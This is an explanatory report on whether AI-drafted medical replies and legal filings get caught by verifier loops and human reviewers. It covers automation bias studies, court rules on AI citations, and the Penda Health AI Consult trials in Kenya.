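Masimov and colleagues report that the loop reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of final answers. From the doctor's review, they also estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The two figures can't be used to confirm each other, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims.

The 1.7% is 32 of the 1,920 final answers. It includes only answers with a real error that the verifier was still flagging when the loop stopped. An answer that the verifier accepted counts as error-free, even if it contains an error.

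The 3.2% error rate applies to individual claims that the verifier accepted, not to whole answers, and projects to about 452 wrong claims out of 14,274. The 1,920 answers contained an average of about seven accepted claims each, so if errors were spread at random, roughly one answer in five would contain at least one. The 3.2% is imprecise because it rests on five errors found by one doctor. Its 95% range is 0.7% to 6.7% of claims, which would put errors in about 5% to 40% of answers, and even 5% is three times the headline figure.

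The later rewriting can't have removed many of these errors. The verifier flagged 606 claims in total, so at most 606 answers contained a flagged claim, and at least two-thirds of the answers stayed exactly as GPT-5.4 wrote them.

The claim that the loop cut hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude" has a similar weakness, because it compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, and both counts leave out everything the verifier missed. The errors the doctor found were modest. Two answers, for instance, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers think a simple comparison of numbers and recommendation wording would have caught four of the five errors.

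### When a loop reduces errors

Whether a loop helps depends on five quantities:

- e, the share of claims in the draft that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags (its recall)
- s, the share of flagged wrong claims that the rewrite repairs
- f, the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake
- h, the share of those false alarms that the rewrite turns into errors

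The loop repairs a share e·d·s of all claims. Correct claims make up 1 − e of the draft, so it damages a share (1 − e)·f·h. The error rate afterwards is:

new error rate = e − e·d·s + (1 − e)·f·h

Errors therefore fall only if:

e·d·s > (1 − e)·f·h

The table applies this to two drafts of 1,000 claims, with d = 0.4, s = 0.65, f = 0.02 and h = 0.2. These values are illustrative but close to the cardiology results.

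| | Weaker draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 50 | 5 |
| Errors flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Errors repaired | 13 | 1.3 |
| Correct claims flagged | 19 | 19.9 |
| Correct claims damaged | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Errors at the end | about 41 | about 8 |

With these values, the loop improves a draft that starts with more than about 15 errors per 1,000 claims and makes a draft with fewer errors worse.

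The first column is also a fair guess at what the loop achieved in the cardiology study. If the verifier caught 284 errors and missed about 452, about 5% of the claims in the first drafts were wrong, and the verifier caught 39% of those errors. The loop would then have removed somewhat less than a fifth of all errors, which is useful but far short of a tenfold reduction.

Zhang gives an equivalent formula that combines d·s into a recovery rate and f·h into a harm rate. Two results from that study show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B at first got only 17% of a set of school maths problems right, while Llama-3.1-70B got 89% of the yes-or-no reading questions right. On a second pass, each model corrected 35% of its wrong answers. The smaller model also spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, but it had so few of them that its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points. The larger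 model lost 1.1 points, although it spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers.

A hospital usually won't know the verifier's recall, but it can measure precision by having someone review the flags. Errors fall only if precision exceeds h ÷ (s + h), which is about 24% in the example. The same verifier has a precision of 51% on the weaker draft and 9% on the better one, because the better draft contains fewer real errors but produces the same number of false alarms.

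The formula treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that a rewrite changes only the flagged claims. The second assumption did not hold for the research agents that dropped parts of their reports. If, contrary to the first, changing a correct dose to a wrong one did five times as much harm as a typical repair prevented, the right-hand side would have to be five times larger. The break-even point would then rise to about 71 errors per 1,000 claims, and rewriting even the weaker draft would do more harm than good.

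### What changes as drafting models improve

A firm that switches to a better drafting model lowers e, and a loop that used to help can then start to add errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to find and repair, which would lower d and s. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The 16.7% figure is uncertain because that model made few errors. Lu and colleagues also found little benefit from self-checking in newer reasoning models, probably because these already check their work while answering.

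The verifier therefore has to improve along with the writer, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. One way is to rewrite a claim only if two verifiers refute it. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 confirmed 82% of the real hallucinations but only 48% of the wrong refutations. Requiring both verifiers to agree would lower the break-even point in the example from about 15 errors per 1,000 claims to about nine. The weaker draft would still end with about 41 errors. The better one would end with about six instead of eight, which is still more than if it were left alone.

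A more cautious design shows the flags to a person instead of rewriting the draft. The software then can't damage a correct claim, so h depends on the reader. For the better draft, the reader would receive about 22 flags, two of them for real errors.

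## Human review and the rules that require it

Hospitals, law firms and brokers usually make a person responsible for the last check, because a person can notice things that nobody told the software to look for. A doctor may remember that a patient is trying for a baby, and a lawyer may know that a judge would never have written a sentence the draft attributes to them. But people miss many errors in drafts that look finished, and most rules on AI-written documents require a check without specifying how to do it.

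### Why people miss errors in fluent drafts

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

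Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could see the image and had the training to judge it, so the wrong suggestion itself seems to have misled them.

Choosing a category for a mammogram differs from reading a letter, and the suggestions came from the researchers, not from a real product. The review raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Some evidence suggests that good prose is a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which health professionals compared ten replies by GPT-3.5 with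 ten by doctors. They rated the model's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

Time pressure makes review less careful, since a doctor with 40 messages to answer before going home will probably skim the drafts. A run of good drafts has the same effect, because if the last 30 were fine, the doctor has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Better software makes these runs longer.

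Omissions are even harder to notice, because the doctor has to think of the missing question independently, just after reading a sensible paragraph about something else.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians on this task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The physicians came from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation.

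Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typing error in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. The third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

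In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error for each of the four faulty drafts. Fifteen failed to fix the reply about the child. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited something else and left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that a doctor checked the facts.

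Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a reply with an error in it.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the page. They write that doctors may be "so overextended that any technology promising a reprieve is eagerly adopted".

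The experiment was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The patients were fictional, so the physicians had no history with them and their mistakes could not harm anyone. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, and a tired doctor might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without AI.

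Doctors in ordinary practice could miss errors at a higher or lower rate. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is a high proportion, and if rarer errors make readers less watchful, real clinics may miss a larger share. But a doctor who knows that the child has diabetes would be quicker to see the danger. The study is good evidence that competent doctors can miss dangerous errors, but weak evidence of how often they do.

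### What a careful check costs

A draft saves time only if reading and correcting it is quicker than writing a reply. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They gathered 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural American hospital system and used most of them to train models. The result that made the news, a cut in editing of about a quarter, comes from the study's main test, which used only 100 partly artificial messages modelled on real ones.

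The researchers used software to compare each draft with a reply that an expert clinician had written to the same message, and to count what the clinician would have had to delete and add. No clinician actually edited the drafts. The best commercial system was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions describing what good replies contain. On average, the clinician could have kept 20% of its draft, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into an expected saving of 26%. A much smaller model they had trained reached 25%.

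When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the saving was only 24%, because good clinicians answer the same message differently. So the figures above don't mean that three-quarters of the text was wrong. A doctor who was happy to send sentences in someone else's style would save more than 26%, but would also be more likely to accept a false sentence.

The study also found that drafts tend to leave out questions about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but three small models without special instructions did so in only 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust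 her diet while on the drug. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft may have contained no false sentence, in which case checking its claims one by one would not have revealed the missing question.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may be slower than one who writes from scratch, and guesses that drafts won't help much until that share falls below 30%. The researchers have not yet timed doctors at work, so their suggestion that editing can take longer than writing is untested.

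Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut the time taken to reply to patient messages by 7%, or about 20 seconds a reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. This implies that a reply normally takes nearly five minutes. If a doctor spent another 20 seconds checking each draft, perhaps against the patient's medication list, that would cancel the saving.

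Those 20 seconds might still be worth it. If one draft in 100 contained a dangerous error and the extra look caught half of them, catching one error would take 200 looks, or about 67 minutes, which is a small effort compared with treating a neglected blood clot. But the doctor would find nothing in the other 199 drafts, and a clinic that bought the software to save time would save little. A manager who judges the tool by minutes saved therefore rewards doctors for skimming.

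### Sullivan & Cromwell's second review

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms on Wall Street, and its clients include OpenAI. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, a company linked to forced-labour scam centres in Cambodia. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found false citations in the motion.

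On 18 April, two days after learning of the errors, partner Andrew Dietderich sent the judge a letter of apology. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes much of it. The firm had two compulsory training modules on AI, tracked who completed them, and told lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policies, and that the firm's separate review of citations had missed the errors.

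The firm attached a list of about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, including wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. The firm said some of the errors were clerical and unrelated to AI, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. This suggests that its review would have been weak even without AI. The letter did not name the AI tool, according to PYMNTS, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a general chatbot or a specialist legal product.

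A second reviewer helps most when they check the work from scratch. If two people each independently catch a third of the errors, together they catch about 56%. If the second person assumes the first has looked up the cases, the pair may catch barely more than a third. Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check every line, and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. This is expensive, but it keeps the second check from becoming a formality.

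In the 2025 Alabama case Johnson v. Dunn, lawyers filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT after each left the checking to someone else, according to EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* One lawyer added the citations to a colleague's drafts without looking them up. The colleague signed and filed the motions without checking the additions, and didn't know they came from AI. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on the motions, assumed that others had verified the citations. Since 2023, their firm had required lawyers to get permission to use AI for research and to check the results fully.

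### What the rules make a person do

The table compares the main rules by the action they require. A person can comply with several of them by signing a document they have barely read, although they can then be punished for signing it if someone finds an error.

| Rule | What someone must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, US federal trial courts | Sign the filing, which certifies a reasonable inquiry into facts and law | In force |
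| American Bar Association (ABA) Opinion 512 | Verify AI output as closely as the tool and task require | Advice since July 2024, not binding in itself |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Sign, which states that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| New York Part 161 | Understand the tool's limits and file nothing with invented authorities | Introduced in 2026 |
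| Connecticut court rule | Independently verify citations and evidence that AI produced | Issued in June 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Certify that a human checked the AI-assisted filing | Adopted in November 2026; proposed start 1 January 2027 |
| California law on patient messages | Label AI messages about a patient's health, or have a licensed clinician read and review them | In force since January 2025 |
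| NHS England guidance on scribes | Use only products assessed for safety and registered as medical devices | Issued in April 2025 |
| Ontario's scribe programme | Review notes under guidelines, with no confirmation in the software | Sign-off under study for future purchases |
| FINRA rules | Supervise messages to customers, whoever or whatever drafted them | In force |

The Supreme Court of Florida made every signature on a court filing a statement that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The rule doesn't mention AI, and it also covers people without a lawyer. Several local courts had ordered people to disclose their use of AI, each in a different way, and the Supreme Court wanted one standard. Local courts may no longer impose their own AI disclosure requirements. Penalties under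 the rule range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. UNC Law Library sees the change as a sign of how much work false citations create for court staff.

Under New York's rule, people who plan to use AI should understand what it can and can't do, so the rule comes closer to regulating the tool (NY Daily Record, 2026). Connecticut's rule covers evidence as well as legal authorities, and judges can end a case over a breach (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

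The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, goes furthest in requiring human review. The rule it proposed in September would require anyone who used AI to prepare a document to certify that a human checked whether the authorities exist, the quotations are right and the legal analysis is reliable. Under the proposal, the court could fine a lawyer, strike the document, treat an argument as abandoned or dismiss the appeal. These details come from a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи, створені за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The court has since adopted a rule requiring human review, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). No other federal appeals court had such a rule when the proposal came out.

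A rule that applies only to AI-assisted documents can fail when the signer doesn't know that AI was involved. The Alabama lawyer who signed the two motions didn't know, so a question about AI would not have prompted him to check. Florida's wording avoids this problem by covering every citation. The Tenth Circuit's wording handles misused cases better because it explicitly covers the legal analysis. A court could combine the two by requiring every signer to confirm that a person has read the cited passages and that the passages support the argument.

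California's law on patient messages has a different weakness. A clinic that sends an AI-written message about a patient's health must say that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave this out if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, so patients may get no warning when a rushed doctor has only skimmed it. In the Baltimore experiment, each error got past most of the physicians, yet their replies would probably have qualified for the exemption.

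In England, checks on ambient scribes begin before a doctor reviews any notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS organisations should use only scribes that have gone through a safety assessment and are registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements on accuracy. These checks reduce the number of errors that reach the doctor, but they don't identify which notes contain the remaining ones.

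Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors should review their notes, but the AI scribe software doesn't make them confirm that they have. The auditor, whose office had found errors from all 20 approved scribes, recommended that vendors add this step. Supply Ontario said it agreed, but it promised only to work with vendors on "the feasibility" of requiring confirmation in future purchases. That promise doesn't cover the scribes already on its list.

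A confirmation button would record who accepted a note and when, which would help an investigator after an injury, but it might not prevent the injury. The Baltimore physicians already had to press "send" and still did not notice the blood clot. A doctor who confirms 25 notes a day will soon do it by habit.

In American finance, the duty to review a message depends on how many people receive it. FINRA's rules generally require a senior person to approve a communication before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For letters to individual clients, a firm can review just a sample, sometimes after sending them, so an AI-drafted letter may reach a client before anyone except the adviser has read it. FINRA's 2026 oversight report describes practices that firms might adopt, such as having people review a model's output for errors and bias, keeping logs of prompts and answers,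 and recording which version of the model they used, but it creates no new duties. The logs could be especially useful because a client who loses money usually has no other record of how the advice was produced.

### Whether signatures and fines change behaviour

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule much like the Tenth's and dropped it in 2024. The rule would have required lawyers and people without lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any text it produced. In many of the 13 public comments, people argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. The judges agreed and posted a reminder on the court's website instead.

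Two years later the court fined a lawyer for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In that order, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that false AI citations were "a problem that is getting worse—not better", despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. The court still relied on its existing powers. The Tenth Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from similar experience. Its clerk told Reuters that lawyers already have to check their filings, but that the court keeps receiving AI-assisted documents that nobody has checked properly.

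There is a strong case that existing rules are enough to punish lawyers who misuse AI. The Sixth Circuit found that the misuse of AI fits comfortably within rules on lawyers' conduct, and that judges can order lawyers to say whether they used it, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. A new certificate mostly repeats a duty every lawyer already has.

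But the old rules have gaps. Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about discovery, the stage when each side obtains evidence from the other. Both motions in Johnson v. Dunn were discovery motions, so the judge had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires proof of bad faith or something close to it. She found that the lawyers' recklessness met that test. In a milder case, a judge might not have been able to punish the lawyers.

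She also rejected a fine as too weak. Courts in earlier cases had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000, and she reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. Instead, she removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, made them show the order to their other clients and reported them to the licensing authorities. EDRM's article questions whether severe public punishment is the right answer, given the damage to careers and the value of the technology. Severe punishment could also make lawyers less willing to admit a mistake early, when a correction would do the most good.

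Penalties still vary widely. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge thought a federal prosecutor's conduct would ordinarily deserve serious sanctions, but gave him only a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered. In October 2026, a New York judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions on a lawyer ordered him to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken the rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

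The growing number of cases doesn't prove that fines fail, since lawyers' use of AI is growing too. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check random samples of briefs, ideally from similar courts with and without a new rule. Florida would be a good place to start, because its rule began on a known date.

Small fines may do little to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to check. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $1,500. If the lawyer expects a one-in-ten chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected penalty is only $300. The risk to the lawyer's reputation may matter far more, and a suspension would matter more still.

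Fines also work best on people who know they are taking a risk, and someone with automation bias thinks the draft is fine. Most of the Baltimore physicians trusted the drafts, and a larger penalty might not have made them suspicious of the reply about the child. But it might persuade a hospital or law firm to organise its checks better, which an individual doctor or junior lawyer often can't do.

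Orders to repay the other side may have a more practical effect, because a firm that expects to recover its costs has more reason to check an opponent's brief. Opponents often find false citations, as in New York, where the $39,000 goes to the lawyers who uncovered them.

### Reviews that could catch more

Experiments have shown more about what reviewers miss than about how to help them catch it, so the best ideas for improving review rest on indirect evidence.

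One way to improve review is to have reviewers write down their own assessment before seeing the draft. A doctor who reads a message about nausea and writes "pregnant?" will notice if the draft doesn't ask about it. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw the suggestion from the start. If they had been required to record a rating first, they would at least have had something to compare it with. This takes time, so a clinic might reserve it for messages that mention chest pain, breathlessness or a sick child.

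Software could also prompt the doctor instead of writing the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest short "nudges" on topics where clinicians differ, such as a reminder to consider asking about symptoms. The doctor then has to decide whether to ask a question, which is easier than noticing that one is missing. The researchers haven't tested whether nudges improve replies.

Placing the evidence next to each claim should make false statements easier to catch, because the reviewer doesn't have to search the record. The one expert who tried the system for damaged medical devices took longer over the final review but still saved time overall, so careful review doesn't rule out a net saving. Highlighting may lead readers to treat unhighlighted text as safe. It also helps only if people act on it, and researchers have studied whether clinicians in Kenya act on AI alerts.

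Planted errors would let an organisation measure its own reviewers. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. A hospital could add a known error to a few drafts each week, record whether the doctor caught it, and have the software correct it before anything reached a patient. The arithmetic is simple:

estimated recall = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors inserted

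estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ estimated recall

Suppose doctors catch 14 of 40 planted errors in a month, a recall of 35%. If they also caught 21 real errors, the drafts probably contained about 60 real errors, and about 39 got through. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. AI checkers often catch planted errors more easily than real ones, so the number that got through could well be higher. The hospital should also plant omissions, by removing a fact that the doctor needs, because otherwise it will measure only the errors that are easiest to see.

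The tests might also keep doctors alert, since they would know that some drafts contain a mistake and would soon learn if they had missed one. Whether this would last is uncertain, and doctors might resent the tests if managers used the scores to punish them. A law firm could run such a test more easily by putting an invented quotation in an internal draft, seeing whether the second reviewer finds it, and removing it before filing the brief.

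## Trials of AI checking in everyday work

A check that finds errors in a stored collection of documents may do little good in a busy clinic, where someone has to see the warning in time, believe it and change something. A trial in everyday work has to show first that finished documents contain fewer errors when staff have the check, and then that fewer people are injured or lose money. The second is much harder to show, because most errors hurt nobody.

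The largest trials so far took place at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its software, AI Consult, checks notes that clinicians write themselves, so the trials are only indirect evidence about checks on AI-written text. A doctor might accept a correction to an AI's draft more readily than a correction to their own diagnosis. The trials are still valuable because they track how clinicians respond to the software's warnings and how this affects patients.

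### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Whenever the officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult sends the entries so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems that should trigger an alert. A green tick means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can still leave the note unchanged.

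OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a clinician diagnosed only tonsillitis, although a blood test in the same record showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the missing diagnosis and the clinician added it, but the software can't detect symptoms that nobody entered in the record.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives the first group as 20,859, which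 matches the total, so the study's figure probably has two digits swapped.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. During the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study's other figures imply that the share of visits the raters judged to contain a treatment error was about 49% with the tool and 57% without it, so the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits.

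Installing the software alone did not achieve this. In February, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians and showed each of them how their record on red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group. The study therefore tested the software together with a management campaign. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without.

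The raters had only the notes to judge from. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The raters may have scored some notes higher because they recorded more, even if the care was the same. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Because they didn't know which group a visit belonged to, this disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one.

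OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda, which built AI Consult. Random allocation and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but an independent test is still needed.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. Patients' later behaviour can be a misleading measure of good care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

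### Better notes but no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients. Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

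The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

The physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

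Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial neither showed that AI Consult helped patients nor ruled out a benefit.

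The better-rated treatment plans did not clearly lead to better prescribing. In a sample of patients with fever, 42% received proper antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these samples were small, but there is no evidence in them that prescribing improved as much as the notes did.

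### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen if a larger share of patients in the group with the tool are at clinics where treatment fails more often. In the following invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
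|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 failures in 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 failures in 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 failures in 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The total makes the tool look harmful because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids the problem by mainly comparing patients within the same clinic.

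The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so some clinics supplied a larger share of one group than of the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. This imbalance probably explains the difference between the raw and adjusted results, but we can't be certain because Agweyu and colleagues don't give the failure rate at each clinic. The adjustment for individual clinicians could also have contributed, since one clinician with many failures affects a raw total more than an adjusted estimate.

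The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect. But each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more or fewer could change the estimate noticeably.

### How small an effect the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A common rule of thumb shows why a smaller effect would need a much larger trial:

patients per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

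Here p is the average failure rate and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 2% to 1%, p is 0.015 and d is 0.01, so each group needs about 2,400 patients. The trial needed more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and some patients drop out. With the researchers' allowances for both, the rule gives a total of about 7,900 patients, fairly close to their target of 9,000. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the total rises to about 37,000.

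Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, said treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care", according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. He estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. At that rate, AI Consult would prevent about 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. The model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify the expense.

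Notes can improve a lot without much change in treatment failure, because many common illnesses get better even after poor treatment. A child with a cold will usually recover whether or not the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. The harm from such an error may also take longer than 14 days to appear, or affect someone else, for example when overuse of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria.

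### From alert to action

An alert helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it. NPR reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified.

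Ignored alerts account for only some of the 716 unjustified decisions. At least 289 would still have been partial responses even if the panel had objected to every decision to ignore or fully follow the advice. A clinician might, for example, add a missing test result to the note but leave the prescription unchanged. A hospital that records only whether doctors open or acknowledge alerts would miss these partial responses.

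Some apparent mistakes may have had good reasons that the panel couldn't see in the record. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained that AI Consult raised red alerts about injections even when the note explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But ignoring alerts can also be dangerous. In the same study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the software had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably.

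Some of the advice is wrong, so getting clinicians to follow more of it would not fully solve the problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians left 62% of the notes unchanged, but they fully or partly adopted the harmful recommendations in 67 of the 115 responses that contained them. Follow-up found no resulting injuries.

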